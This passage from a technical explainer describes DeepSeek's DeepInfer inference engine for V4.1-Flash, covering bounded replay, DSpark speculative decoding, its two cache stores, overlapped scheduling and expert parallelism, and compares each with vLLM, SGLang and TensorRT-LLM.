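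The December release narrowed the gap considerably. Ascend now has production code and published figures, which are stronger evidence of practical use than a laboratory benchmark. But by ifeng's reading of DeepSeek's own comparison, an Ascend 950DT generates only about a third as much revenue per hour as a leading Nvidia chip.

Nvidia and Ascend chips are both supported in production, but the two platforms are not equal. A slower chip can still be the better purchase if it is cheap enough or if export controls block access to the faster one. For a Chinese company in that position, an engine that runs well on Ascend is worth having even if the Nvidia version is faster.

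### Ascend support in vLLM and SGLang

vLLM supports Ascend through vLLM Ascend, a plugin with its own releases. It covers more Huawei hardware than DeepInfer does, but new models can take longer to arrive. DeepSeek V4 came out in late April 2026, and SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* reports that V4-Pro worked well on Nvidia chips from the start with both vLLM and SGLang. According to vLLM Ascend's *Release Notes* (2026), the plugin first supported V4 on 3 June and added full support on the Ascend 950 on 16 June, nearly eight weeks after the launch. (Huawei had demonstrated V4 on its chips at launch, so the hardware was not what held the plugin back.)

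The notes also list serious faults. In the July test version, V4-Pro could use more and more memory on the A3 and 950 until the service failed. A Qwen model on the 950 alternated between right and wrong answers in one setup, and the load balancer could return an empty response marked as successful. Later versions may have fixed these faults, but an operator should still test the plugin under sustained load, because a short trial would miss a slow memory leak.

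Whether the plugin runs V4.1-Flash is unconfirmed. The plugin's version numbers follow those of vLLM, which added the model in 0.30.0. vLLM Ascend's V4-Flash guide refers to plugin version 0.25.0 for speculative decoding on the A2 and A3, so the plugin may have been several versions behind.

SGLang's main documentation includes an Ascend tutorial, which describes the older V4-Flash as fully supported in version 0.5.16, including separate prefill and decode. The tutorial's tuned settings are for 8 or 16 A3 cards and use weights converted to 8-bit integers, so answers may differ slightly from those from DeepSeek's original weights. The V4.1 guide gives settings for Nvidia and AMD chips, but apparently none for Ascend.

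DeepInfer is therefore the only one of the four with documented support for V4.1-Flash on Ascend. The other projects may add support too, because they can adopt DeepSeek's public Ascend kernels. Owners of A2 or A3 machines can use only vLLM or SGLang, and would probably have to run the older V4-Flash.

### What does supporting one model gain and lose?

A general engine has to choose among kernels for many models, chips and number formats, and a wrong choice can slow it down. SGLang's developers warn users not to override its automatic choices for V4.1, because doing so can send the model's 8-bit arithmetic to a slow fallback kernel that takes up most of each decode step. DeepInfer's developers can make these choices in advance because they know how many layers the model has, which layers share a cache, and that every token goes to six of 384 experts.

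DeepInfer is also simpler to test, because DeepSeek has far fewer combinations of chips and settings to check. vLLM's guide to V4.1-Flash has different settings for each chip and often for each level of traffic, and its developers must keep all of them working while dozens of changes arrive every day. One model may also be enough for much of DeepSeek's own business. When V4.1-Flash launched, the company retired V4-Flash and moved its users to the new model.

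The speed advantage over vLLM and SGLang is probably smaller than it sounds, because both already have code written specially for V4.1. On Blackwell, vLLM can use DeepSeek's own kernels for the experts, for attention and for selecting which stored tokens to read. A general engine can therefore use highly specialized code for the layers that do most of the arithmetic and still run other models.

A company that uses V4.1-Flash for chat and another model for search needs a second engine besides DeepInfer, with its own settings, updates and faults to learn. The company also can't use DeepInfer to test whether a competitor's new model is better or cheaper. DeepInfer might load a fine-tuned copy of V4.1-Flash, since the September and October versions differ only in their weights, but a model with a different structure would need new code.

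DeepInfer's users also depend on DeepSeek's timetable. DeepSeek plans to add code for its future models, but it released DeepInfer nearly six weeks after V4.1-Flash. If support for the next model is similarly late, anyone who wants to run that model on launch day will have to start with vLLM or SGLang, then decide whether switching to DeepInfer is worth the effort.

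## How does DeepInfer reduce the computation each request needs?

Most of DeepInfer's savings come from the model's design. DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash so that an engine can skip half the layers for most of a prompt, keep a very small KV cache, and discard part of that cache within minutes. DeepInfer has the code to exploit this design, but vLLM and SGLang run the same model and can use most of the same optimizations.

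### An encoder, a decoder and a small cache

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes a stack of 40 layers. For every token, each layer updates a list of numbers called the token's hidden state and passes it to the next layer. In an ordinary model, every layer computes its keys and values from the hidden state it receives, so the engine has to run the whole prompt through every layer to fill the KV cache.

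In V4.1-Flash, the first 20 layers form a causal encoder, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and the last 20 form a decoder. The decoder computes its long-range keys and values from the hidden states at the top of the encoder, using a multiplication that takes little compute. Most prompt tokens therefore never need to enter the decoder, while tokens of the answer still go through all 40 layers. This is why the model uses about 8 billion weights per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode.

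The split reduces arithmetic but not memory use. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) analyzes a simplified version of the design in which every layer keeps its own keys and values, and finds that the total cache is as large as in an ordinary model. DeepSeek uses other methods to shrink the cache.

Every layer uses sliding-window attention (SWA), which covers the last 128 tokens. All but the first two layers also use compressed sparse attention to reach further back. A small component called the indexer scores stored entries from the whole conversation against the current token and selects the 512 highest-scoring. Attention reads only those entries and the window, so a decoder layer reads at most 640 positions, even in a million-token prompt.

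Scoring a million entries in every layer would itself take a lot of computation, so only the first decoder layer scores them all. It passes on a shortlist of up to 16,384 positions. Four later decoder layers each select 512 positions from that shortlist, and the remaining decoder layers reuse the most recent selection. DeepSeek calculates that lengthening the context from 4,000 tokens to a million increases the arithmetic for each new token by only a quarter.

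The layers also share their stored entries. Only four of the 40 write any long-range entries, and the others read the most recent set below them. In the encoder, each entry also merges two tokens into one:

| Layers | Long-range entries | Bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | None (window only) | 0 |
| 3–8 | One shared set, one entry per two tokens | 178 |
| 9–14 | One shared set, one entry per two tokens | 178 |
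| 15–20 | One shared set, one entry per two tokens | 178 |
| 21–40 | One shared set, one entry per token | 356 |
| Total | | 890 |

The 356 bytes cover an entry and its indexer key. The entry has 512 four-bit numbers, which take 256 bytes, plus a one-byte scale factor for every 16 numbers, which adds 32. The key takes 64 bytes for its 128 numbers and four for scale factors.

A million-token prompt therefore needs 890 megabytes of long-range cache. Helix's explainer on the model gives 0.87 gibibytes for the exact limit of 1,048,576 tokens. The windows add about 2.6 megabytes (40 layers × 128 tokens × 512 bytes, before scale factors), regardless of prompt length. V4-Flash would need about four times as much long-range cache. The OPT model in the first section, at 800 kilobytes per token, would need 800 gigabytes for a million-token prompt.

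The 890-byte figure is too low for capacity planning, though. On four H200s, vLLM has 38.5 gibibytes per GPU for the cache and reports room for about 20 million tokens, which is roughly 2,000 bytes per token. Window state, padding and a larger number format could each explain part of the difference. Even at 2,000 bytes per token the cache is small, and according to the guide, the weights and the batch size are what limit capacity.

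### SWA bounded replay

The windows complicate this design because each layer has to compute window keys and values from its own hidden states, whereas layers can share long-range entries. If prefill stops at the top of the encoder, the decoder's windows are empty, but the model needs their keys and values to generate the first tokens of the answer.

Filling them exactly requires more than the last 128 tokens. The last token's hidden state near the top of the decoder depends on a 128-token window in the layer below. The earliest token in that window depends on another 128 tokens one layer further down, and so on. Over 20 layers, these dependencies reach back 20 × 128 = 2,560 tokens.

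Bounded replay cuts the chain off:

1. The engine runs the whole new part of the prompt through the encoder and stores the long-range entries.
2. It takes the encoder's output for the last 128 tokens and runs only those through the decoder.
3. In each decoder layer, these tokens can use window attention only among themselves. The first sees just itself, the second sees two tokens, and the last sees all 128.
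4. The engine keeps the resulting window keys and values and starts to decode.

This gives every decoder layer a full window, but the contents are approximate. The first of the 128 tokens lacks the 127 preceding neighbors it would normally attend to. It can still attend to up to 512 long-range entries from anywhere in the prompt, but its hidden state comes out slightly different, and the layers above take that changed state as input.

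If each token's pass through a layer counts as one unit of work, a 10,000-token prompt takes 400,000 units across all 40 layers. With bounded replay, it takes 200,000 in the encoder and 2,560 in the decoder, or 51% of the original total. This matches DeepSeek's claim, reported by Riley, that the technique nearly halves total prefill computation.

Exact recovery would still save some computation on a prompt that long, which would take 251,200 units. It is much harder to justify for agents, which often add a short message to a long cached conversation. For 500 new tokens, the encoder needs 10,000 units and bounded replay needs 2,560. Exact recovery would need 51,200 units to repair the windows, about five times what the encoder needs to process the message.

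Decoder replay speeds up prefill by less than the layer count suggests. LMSYS tested it in SGLang with batches of eight 8,000-token prompts. SGLang runs 21 layers over the whole prompt and 19 over only the last 128 tokens, skipping work that the model barely needs. This should allow a speedup of almost 1.9 times, but prefill throughput rose by a factor of 1.56 on eight H200s and 1.37 on four GB300s. A shortfall is unsurprising because prefill includes work that replay doesn't remove, such as traffic between chips.

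#### Resuming an old conversation

DeepSeek uses the same trick in the encoder for a different problem. When a user returns to a conversation after an hour, for example, the long-range entries are still in storage, but the encoder's windows are gone. The engine rebuilds the windows by replaying the last 128 tokens of the stored conversation together with the new message, rather than the 2,560 tokens that exact recovery would again require. It leaves the stored long-range entries unchanged.

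The engine uses the approximate windows to help compute the new message's long-range entries, which it then stores. The same conversation can therefore leave slightly different numbers in the cache, depending on where the engine resumed it. Anyone who wants exactly repeatable outputs would have to control the state of the cache as well as the batch.

#### Does replay make the answers worse?

DeepSeek reports that both kinds of replay have a negligible effect on quality. There is good reason to expect this for decoder replay, because the model had a chance to adapt to the approximate windows when DeepSeek simulated decoder replay late in training.

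There is little outside evidence on how decoder replay affects accuracy. LMSYS ran AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, with replay off and on, and the model got 453 of 480 sampled answers right both times. This rules out a gross fault in the code. But decoder replay leaves nothing out of prompts with 128 tokens or fewer, and AIME problems are usually only a paragraph long. A test with long documents or long coding sessions, where replay leaves out real context, would be much more informative.

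SGLang's developers warn in their guide that bounded replay is not numerically equivalent to full prefill. When a request asks for the probabilities of the prompt's own tokens, the engine runs the whole prompt through the late layers. The developers also suggest turning replay off when SGLang generates text for reinforcement learning and the probabilities have to match those in the training program.

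#### Which engines have adopted it?

SGLang had both decoder and encoder replay at launch, but operators had to turn them on. Decoder replay is now on by default in supported Nvidia and AMD setups, while encoder replay is still optional. In the launch version, encoder replay did not work with speculative decoding, so operators had to choose between resuming conversations with less computation and generating answers faster.

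vLLM turns decoder replay on by default on AMD chips, and its tuned settings for the B200 also prepare for it. AMD users need a build from 13 October or later, because earlier ones crash the first time a prompt matches a stored opening. Whether vLLM has encoder replay is unconfirmed.

There is no evidence of either kind for bounded replay in TensorRT-LLM. Bounded replay only makes sense for a model designed like V4.1-Flash, so Nvidia would have little reason to add it before supporting that model. DeepInfer's public code includes bounded replay, but operators of vLLM or SGLang lose little by not having DeepInfer's version.

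### DSpark: which guesses are worth checking?

Bounded replay speeds up prefill. For decode, DeepInfer uses DSpark, a form of speculative decoding that Cheng, Yu and colleagues at Peking University and DeepSeek introduced in *DSpark* (2026).

A draft model can guess several tokens one after another, which is slow, or in parallel, which is fast but means that no guess can depend on the others. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek推理提速80%，DSpark到底做对了什么？* (2026) explains that if "of course" and "no problem" are both likely replies, a parallel drafter can mix them and produce "of problem". In the chat tests the article describes, the chance that the main model accepted a purely parallel drafter's guess fell from 0.72 at the first position to 0.63 at the seventh.

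In V4.1-Flash, DSpark uses three small layers to guess the tokens at five positions in one pass. The Markov head, a step that takes very little computation, then adjusts each guess to fit the one before it. In the same chat tests, this kept the acceptance rate nearly the same across the five positions.

Another small component, the confidence head, estimates the chance that the main model will accept each guess, assuming it has accepted the earlier ones. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so DeepSeek adjusts these estimates to match real acceptance rates. According to 凤凰网科技, this reduced the average error from 3–8% to about 1%.

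In an invented example of how the estimates help, request A is for routine code, and each guess has a 90% chance of being accepted. Request B is an open-ended chat, and each guess has a 60% chance. A guess is only useful if the main model accepts it and all the earlier ones, so the third guess in request B has a 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, chance of being useful.

| Chance that the guess survives | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
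|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request A (code) | 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% | 59% |
| Request B (chat) | 60% | 36% | 22% | 13% | 8% |

If the main model checks all ten guesses, it accepts 5.1 on average. It also adds one token for each request, so the step yields 7.1 tokens. If the engine skips the last three guesses for request B, the model checks 30% fewer guesses and the step still yields 6.6 tokens, a loss of 6%.

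Checking fewer guesses helps when the chip is busy, because it shortens each step. If the step becomes 10% shorter, throughput rises by about 4%. It isn't worthwhile on a quiet chip, where checking takes almost no time. DeepSeek's scheduler therefore combines the estimates with measurements of the engine's speed at different loads to choose how many guesses to check for each request.

According to Riley, selective checking cuts the number of drafted tokens checked per step by about 30% in DeepSeek's own service, for an estimated throughput gain of 4% to 7%. 卜 puts the gain at 6% over a system that always checks all five drafted tokens. Because that system also uses drafting, the gain comes from selective checking alone.

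DeepSeek reported a much larger gain on V4-Flash, where DSpark made each user's answers appear 60% to 85% faster. That figure compares DSpark with DeepSeek's previous drafting system, MTP-1, which checked a fixed two tokens, and it measures speed per user instead of total throughput. The two results are compatible, but only the smaller one measures how much the confidence estimates add to an engine that already drafts five tokens.

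#### DSpark outside DeepInfer

DSpark is also used outside DeepSeek. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) announced support for it on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with a drafter that Inferact trained and released. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports that a version with seven drafted tokens beat an older drafting method, MTP3, on a 285-billion-weight model. That test covered mathematics and code, where the next token is often easy to guess, so the advantage could be smaller in conversation.

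For V4.1-Flash, vLLM and SGLang both use the drafter that comes with the model. They differ from DeepInfer mainly in how they check the drafter's guesses. vLLM can vary how many it checks on Nvidia chips, but its settings for large Dynamo deployments on the B300 and GB300 turn this off, so it checks all five. SGLang has to check a fixed number when prefill and decode run on separate machines.

SGLang's guide turns DSpark on for low latency and off for high throughput, because in large batches drafting takes more processing time than it saves. DeepSeek keeps it on in a very busy service. Selective checking may explain part of the difference, since it removes the least useful work when the chips are busy. The type of traffic also matters, as SGLang's developers find that the main model accepts the most guesses in mathematics and code, fewer in open-ended chat and the fewest in agents' sessions.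 An operator can compare both settings on real requests before choosing.

TensorRT-LLM has long supported other kinds of speculative decoding, including EAGLE and multi-token prediction, but there is no evidence that it has adopted DSpark. V4.1-Flash has no other drafter, so Nvidia would need to add DSpark for TensorRT-LLM to use speculative decoding with this model.

### Two stores for two kinds of cache

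The engine saves computation by reusing earlier prefill work instead of repeating it. On the imaginary chip, a model with 8 billion active weights would take about six seconds to read a 100,000-token conversation. The conversation's long-range cache is only 89 megabytes, which a storage system can deliver in a small fraction of that time.

DeepSeek's service for the older V4 kept long-range entries and windows in the same long-term storage. The windows took up nearly half the space but were useful only for minutes. An agent needs a new window when it moves to its next turn, while the long-range entries from its first turn remain useful for the whole session.

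For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek separated the two:

| | Long-range entries | Encoder windows |
|---|---|---|
| Where | 3FS, DeepSeek's distributed file system | A tenth of each machine's ordinary memory, pooled |
| Capacity | About 100 pebibytes | Not given |
| Kept for | 3 days (agents) or 7 days (chatbots) | About 180 seconds |
| If missing | Prefill from the start of the missing part | Replay of 128 tokens |

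Removing the windows halves the amount that goes into long-term storage, and the compression described above cuts the rest to a quarter, leaving about an eighth of what V4-Flash needed for the same text. At 890 bytes per token, 100 pebibytes could hold the cache for about 126 trillion tokens, or fewer if the file system keeps spare copies. 卜 reports peak speeds of 10 tebibytes per second for reading and about 850 gibibytes per second for writing. Reading is about 12 times as fast as writing, as one would expect if agents write each part of a conversation once and reload it at every turn.

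The short-lived store has a reported hit rate above 98%, even though its entries last only three minutes. This is probably because most follow-up requests come from agents, which return with the result of a tool call within seconds. A person who returns after a longer break will miss the short-lived store, but the engine can still load the long-range entries and replay 128 tokens.

If fewer than 2% of lookups miss, encoder replay affects few requests. Decoder replay runs at every prefill, so a careful test of answer quality should start with decoder replay.

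DeepSeek has not released the code that manages these stores, but other engines have their own ways to manage caches. vLLM can move them to a server's memory or disk, or use Mooncake Store as a pool that many engines share, with rules for what to keep. The scale is usually far smaller than DeepSeek's. In the 64-GPU benchmark setup from vLLM's guide, each of the 32 prefill GPUs has 80 gibibytes of ordinary memory for caches, for a total of 2.5 tebibytes. That is about 40,000 times less than the 3FS cluster, though a benchmark doesn't require conversation caches to be kept for a week.

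SGLang can use 3FS, DeepSeek's own file system. Xie (2025), in *SGLang HiCache*, quotes the hosting company Novita AI, which connected HiCache to 3FS for coding agents on a large Qwen model. Novita reports that its prompt cache hit rate rose from 40% to 80%, average time to first token fell by 56%, and throughput doubled. This is a customer's account on the project's own blog, and the baseline kept too little cache for its traffic. Still, it shows that a company outside DeepSeek can build a useful long-term store from public parts.

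Attention windows make reusing a cache harder for any engine. With an ordinary model, the engine only needs a matching prefix, but a model with windows also requires the window state at the point where the match ends. For V4, LMSYS built ShadowRadix to keep three kinds of cache and two sets of half-finished compressed entries consistent. With V4.1-Flash, encoder replay lets SGLang reuse a prefix even when it has no window state stored at the end of the match.

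TensorRT-LLM has two options for keeping caches outside the GPU, but neither has documented support for V4.1-Flash's split between long-range entries and windows. An operator who wanted to use DeepSeek's arrangement on TensorRT-LLM would have to wait for it to support the model, then check that the cache system discards only the parts that are safe to discard.

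## How does DeepInfer keep many chips busy together?

Skipping computation saves money only if the GPUs use the freed time for other work. In a large service, a GPU often waits for the server's general-purpose processor (the CPU) or for the other GPUs that hold the rest of the model. Much of DeepInfer's upper layer is designed to shorten these waits.

### The gap between two decode steps

The GPU does the model's arithmetic, while the CPU manages the batch. Before each decode step, the CPU chooses the requests and lists where their KV caches are. After the step, it reads the new tokens, updates the length of each answer and checks which requests have finished. In a simple engine, the GPU is idle while the CPU does this work.

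Suppose a step takes the GPU 10 milliseconds, and the CPU then needs 2 milliseconds to process the results and 2 more to prepare the next batch. The whole step takes 14 milliseconds, and the GPU is idle 29% of the time. Each wait is short, but a long answer repeats it many times, as 董道力 (2026) points out in *DeepSeek把成为斩杀线的本事也开源了*. An answer of 2,000 steps would take 28 seconds instead of 20.

Faster kernels make the gap matter more. If DeepSeek halved the GPU's time to five milliseconds, the GPU would be idle 44% of the time. The CPU also has to launch the kernels. According to DeepSeek's technical report, most of V4.1-Flash's 40 layers each use 11 kernels per decode step, which comes to roughly 440 launches. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which covers the previous generation of models, reports that the CPU spends tens or hundreds of microseconds on checks before each launch. At 50 microseconds per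 launch, the checks would take 22 milliseconds, more than twice the GPU's original ten. DeepSeek replaced the Python code for these checks with generated code that takes less than a microsecond.

### A scheduler that works one step ahead

DeepInfer's zero-overhead batch scheduler moves the CPU's work into the time when the GPU is busy. For a batch that finishes after three steps, the timeline looks like this:

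| Period | GPU | CPU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs step 1 | Prepares step 2 |
| 2 | Runs step 2 | Processes the results of step 1, prepares step 3 |
| 3 | Runs step 3 | Processes the results of step 2 |
| 4 | Idle | Processes the results of step 3 |

A real service keeps adding requests, so it spends nearly all its time in the pattern of period 2. In the example above, a step takes 10 milliseconds instead of 14, so the GPU produces 40% more tokens per second.

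The GPU can start step 2 before the CPU has received the token from step 1, because that token is already in the GPU's memory, where step 2 can read it. The CPU queues the kernels in advance, along with CUDA events, which make each operation wait until the ones it depends on have finished.

The CPU still needs the token eventually, to send it to the user and check whether the answer is complete. If step 1 produced an end marker, the GPU may already be running step 2 for a finished request, and the engine then has to discard the extra result.

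### 1,000 cached tokens and three uncertain drafts

Without speculative decoding, each unfinished answer grows by exactly one token per step. With DSpark, it can grow by several, and the CPU has to prepare the next step before the number is available.

雷峰网 describes a request with 1,000 tokens in its cache and three drafted tokens that the main model is checking. The GPU processes the newest token together with the three drafts, so it writes four new cache entries. If the main model rejects every draft, only the first new entry is valid and the cache's true length is 1,001. If it accepts all three, the length is 1,004.

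DeepInfer handles the uncertainty in two stages:

1. The CPU plans for the longest case. It keeps a count of in-flight tokens, those it has sent to the GPU without yet recording the result. Here the count is four, so the CPU allows for 1,004 tokens, plus whatever the next step might add. If that step also processes four tokens, the CPU reserves space for 1,008.
2. The GPU corrects the length. Suppose the main model accepts one draft. A small kernel reads this result directly from GPU memory and changes the length to 1,002 before the next attention step begins.

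If the GPU used 1,004 without the correction, attention would read the keys and values of two rejected drafts, and every later token's position would be two too high. If it used the old length of 1,000, it would miss valid tokens. Sending the true length to the CPU and back would avoid both errors, but it would bring back the wait the scheduler is meant to remove.

The batch also changes between steps. A request in row seven can move to row four when others finish, so DeepInfer gives the GPU a map from each request's new row to its old one. New requests get a special mark because they have no earlier result to look up.

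DeepInfer also delays freeing a finished request's cache, because the GPU may still be running an extra step for that request when the CPU learns it has finished. If the CPU freed the cache immediately, another request could write to the same memory and the GPU might read data from the wrong conversation. DeepInfer puts the memory in a queue and releases it only when it is safe, using a CUDA event to confirm that the GPU has finished any copying. It ignores late results for requests that the scheduler has removed from the batch to make room for others.

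### When is the overhead not zero?

The scheduler can hide the CPU's work only while the GPU is busy. If the GPU needs three milliseconds for a step and the CPU needs four, each step takes four, and the GPU is idle a quarter of the time. 雷峰网 therefore treats "zero overhead" as a goal. The GPU is most likely to be left idle with small batches and fast chips, because both shorten its step.

The extra time at the start and end of a batch matters little in a long-running service, but it would matter in a job of only a few steps. Structured output is probably also harder to overlap, because the list of permitted tokens depends on the token just chosen. If the CPU makes that list, it needs the latest token before the GPU can choose the next one.

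### Why spread decode over 64 to 128 chips?

DeepSeek usually runs prefill with expert parallelism over two to eight chips and decode over 64 to 128. It spreads only the experts over the whole group. Each chip handles attention for its own requests and keeps their KV caches, an arrangement called data-parallel attention. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) explains that this avoids storing the same cache on several chips.

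The benefit for decode follows from the size of the experts. Each one in V4.1-Flash has about 35 million weights, or 19 megabytes in the model's 4-bit format, and each of the 40 layers has 384 of them. The next table uses the imaginary chip from the first section, which reads 2 terabytes per second. It assumes that every chip adds one token from each of 64 requests and that the tokens are spread evenly:

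| Chips in the group | Experts per chip in each layer | Expert weights per chip | Time to read them | Tokens per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48 | 36 GB | 18 ms | 8 |
| 64 | 6 | 4.5 GB | 2.3 ms | 64 |
| 128 | 3 | 2.3 GB | 1.1 ms | 128 |

Each chip does the same amount of arithmetic in every row. Each of its 64 tokens goes to six experts, so an average chip processes 384 token-expert pairs per layer. In larger groups, each chip reads far fewer weights to do this work. It also has more memory left for KV caches, which allows a larger batch.

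Going from 64 chips to 128 shortens each step by only another 1.1 milliseconds, and each step then depends on twice as many chips. The shorter step also leaves the CPU less time to prepare the next one, so wide expert parallelism makes scheduling harder.

Prefill doesn't need such large groups. If two chips each process 8,000 prompt tokens, every expert already receives an average of 250. The chips' arithmetic speed is then the limit, so a larger group would mostly add network traffic.

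#### Hiding the traffic between chips

A simple engine finishes sending tokens to the experts before it starts computing. DeepSeek's MegaMoE kernel divides the experts into small groups called waves. While the chip computes one wave, it receives tokens for the next and sends back results from the previous one. *DeepSeek-V4* reports speedups of 1.50 to 1.73 times over versions that kept these operations separate, and up to 1.96 times for work such as fast agents. DeepSeek tested the method on Nvidia and Ascend chips.

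The network still has to be fast enough for arithmetic to hide its traffic. Each time an expert processes a token, the chip does 6 × *h* × *d* operations and the network carries 3 × *h* bytes, where *h* is the length of the token's hidden state and *d* is the expert's inner width. The arithmetic can therefore hide the traffic if the chip does no more than 2 × *d* operations in the time the network takes to carry one byte. For V4-Pro, that limit is 6,144. V4.1-Flash has narrower experts (*d* = 2,304), so its limit is 4,608 if it sends numbers in the same formats. It would then need a third more network bandwidth than V4-Pro for the same arithmetic speed.

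### Every chip must take the same kind of step

The chips exchange tokens in every layer, so they must all take part in the same exchanges in the same order. If some start a prefill step while others continue with decode, their messages no longer match and the exchange can fail. A group of chips that only runs decode avoids this problem. When an engine handles both stages, its chips need to coordinate their next step, which DeepInfer does through a vote among the chips' schedulers.

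An operator can choose between two voting rules. Under "ALL", the group starts prefill only when every chip meets the conditions for it. Few chips then take part without prompts of their own, but a single new prompt may wait a long time. Under "ANY", one chip with a waiting prompt can switch the whole group to prefill. That prompt starts sooner, but the switch interrupts decode on all the other chips. Each rule has its own minimum interval between switches, which stops the group from changing back and forth too often.

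A chip can't always run a waiting prompt, because it may have no room in its KV cache or no free place in the batch. After the vote, each scheduler therefore tries to build a prefill batch, and the group checks the results. If no chip has anything to run, they all return to decode. If only some do, the others run an empty prefill step, which keeps them in the exchange and lets their experts process tokens from the chips with prompts to run.

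The schedulers can exchange some of these messages between CPUs, which keeps the voting from interfering with the GPUs' work.

### What happens when one expert is too popular?

Even when all the chips run the same kind of step, some can have more work than others. The model chooses experts based on the text, so a batch full of code may send many tokens to the same few experts. The other chips then have to wait for the chip that holds the busiest ones.

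Wider groups are more sensitive to this. Suppose one expert receives four times its usual share of tokens. In the group of eight chips from the table, the chip that holds it has only about 6% more work than average, because it also holds 47 other experts. In the group of 64, that chip has 50% more work than average, and in the group of 128, it has twice the average.

DeepSeek reduces the problem in training by adjusting, after every step, how the model chooses experts. V4.1-Flash uses separate adjustments for text and images, because the total load can look balanced even when one type of input overloads some experts. But the mix of requests in a live service changes, so DeepInfer also has an expert load balancer.

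Such balancers usually place extra copies of busy experts on other chips and divide the tokens among them. In the 64-chip example, the overloaded chip processes 576 token visits, compared with an average of 384. A copy of the busy expert on a quieter chip could take half that expert's tokens and reduce the overloaded chip's load to 448. One extra expert in every layer would take up about 0.75 gigabytes on the chip that holds the copies, which has room for them because its own experts take up only 4.5 gigabytes.

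### The 64-plus-64 minimum

According to Riley, the smallest deployment that DeepSeek describes as efficient uses 64 GPUs for prefill and 64 for decode. With the usual group sizes, the prefill GPUs would form between eight groups of eight and 32 groups of two, and the decode GPUs would form a single group of 64.

The model can run on far fewer chips, as vLLM's two-GPU setups show. DeepSeek's minimum is meant to keep the cost per token low, which depends on traffic as well as hardware. At 64 requests per chip, the decode group needs 4,096 requests in progress at once. With only 500, each expert would receive about eight tokens per step, no more than in the eight-chip example. Most companies would have trouble getting enough requests to fill such a system, even if they could afford it.

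vLLM's largest V4.1-Flash benchmark used 32 GPUs for decode, so a group half as wide as DeepSeek's minimum can also work well. The best size depends on the chips, the network and the number of users. DeepSeek's figure is a good guide for a service like its own, but an operator with a few hundred users can safely ignore it.

### Why can the same prompt give different answers?

Batch size can change an answer because it can change the order in which numbers are added, and rounding makes that order matter. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

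Differences inside a real model are much smaller, but they can matter when two candidate tokens have almost the same probability. A tiny change can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may differ completely.

The order of additions changes with the batch size because the engine divides work differently among the GPU's many small processors. When the batch is small, it can split one request's attention among several processors and add up the partial results. When the batch is larger, it may give the whole request to one processor. Many matrix multiplication kernels also divide their work according to batch size. Batch-invariant kernels keep the order fixed.

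Determinism, a slightly different property, means that running exactly the same job twice gives exactly the same result. It fails if several processors add to one total in whatever order they finish. *DeepSeek-V4* reports this problem mainly in the part of training that calculates how to change the weights. A deterministic engine can still give a different answer when the batch changes, so anyone who needs repeatable answers from a shared service needs both properties. They also need a fixed seed if the engine chooses tokens at random, and the same cache state if it uses bounded replay.

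Repeatability matters most in reinforcement learning, where an inference program generates a model's answers and a training program adjusts the model's weights according to how good they were. If the two programs calculate different probabilities for the same answer, the training program is in effect learning from a slightly different model. DeepSeek wanted its training and inference programs to match bit for bit. Identical outputs also help engineers find faults, because they can rule out chance when an answer changes, but they make very little difference to someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails.

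#### What does it cost?

Fixing the order can leave parts of a chip idle. Suppose a GPU has 100 small processors and a batch has 110 requests of equal length. If each request must stay on one processor, the chip handles 100 requests in the first round and only 10 in the second, while the other 90 processors are idle. The batch takes two rounds to do 1.1 rounds of work.

DeepSeek wrote a second attention kernel for that last, partly filled round. It spreads each request over several processors but adds the numbers in the same order as the main kernel. DeepSeek describes the remaining decode overhead as negligible. For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced Nvidia's standard library with DeepGEMM, which it says matches or beats the usual split method in most major cases.

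These are DeepSeek's own assessments, and they don't include a measured slowdown for the whole engine. DeepSeek also says only "most", so some cases may be slower, probably those with very small batches, where splitting the work helps most. An operator who doesn't need identical outputs has little reason to accept even a small loss of speed.

### What is new, and what did DeepSeek borrow?

Most of these ideas were public well before DeepInfer. The dates below show when each project had or described a feature, which may be later than when it first used it:

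| Mechanism | DeepInfer | vLLM | SGLang | TensorRT-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapped scheduling | October 2026 | December 2025 | December 2024 | 2025 |
| Wide expert parallelism | October 2026 | December 2025 | May 2025 | 2025 |
| Batch-invariant or deterministic mode | October 2026, Nvidia only | By August 2026 | September 2025 | No evidence |

SGLang introduced its overlapped scheduler in version 0.4 under the same name, "zero-overhead batch scheduler", so DeepInfer's basic idea is not new. vLLM calls its version async scheduling, which is also enabled for Huawei chips in vLLM Ascend's V4-Flash guide. DeepInfer's contribution is mostly the details that make the method work with DSpark's varying number of checked tokens.

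Even there, vLLM has a close parallel. Its V4.1-Flash guide shows that adaptive checking requires attention code that works even when the CPU and GPU record different lengths for the same request. The AMD version can't do this, which helps explain why it always checks all five drafts.

For wide expert parallelism, SGLang and vLLM mainly borrowed from DeepSeek. LMSYS published details of an SGLang deployment on 96 H100s in May 2025, a few months after DeepSeek released DeepEP and described its V3 and R1 system. For DeepSeek V4, LMSYS lists both DeepEP and the MegaMoE kernel among the parts SGLang uses. vLLM also has dual-batch overlap, which splits a batch in two so that it can compute one half while sending the other half's tokens between chips. Both engines have expert load balancers that can use an algorithm DeepSeek published in 2025.

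Earlier work also addressed repeatable output. *Vosti* (2026), a paper on verifying deterministic inference, cites 2025 work by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, as well as SGLang's announcement of its deterministic mode on 22 September 2025. *CoRun* (2026) cites the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, and proposes padding as a simpler method. Padding generally means adding dummy entries so that a kernel always works on inputs of the same size.

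DeepInfer's batch-invariant mode remains a clear advantage for V4.1-Flash, because SGLang's own mode can't be used with this model and vLLM's hasn't been confirmed to work with it. However, only teams with B200s or GB200s can use DeepInfer's mode.

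## What do DeepSeek's own operating figures show?

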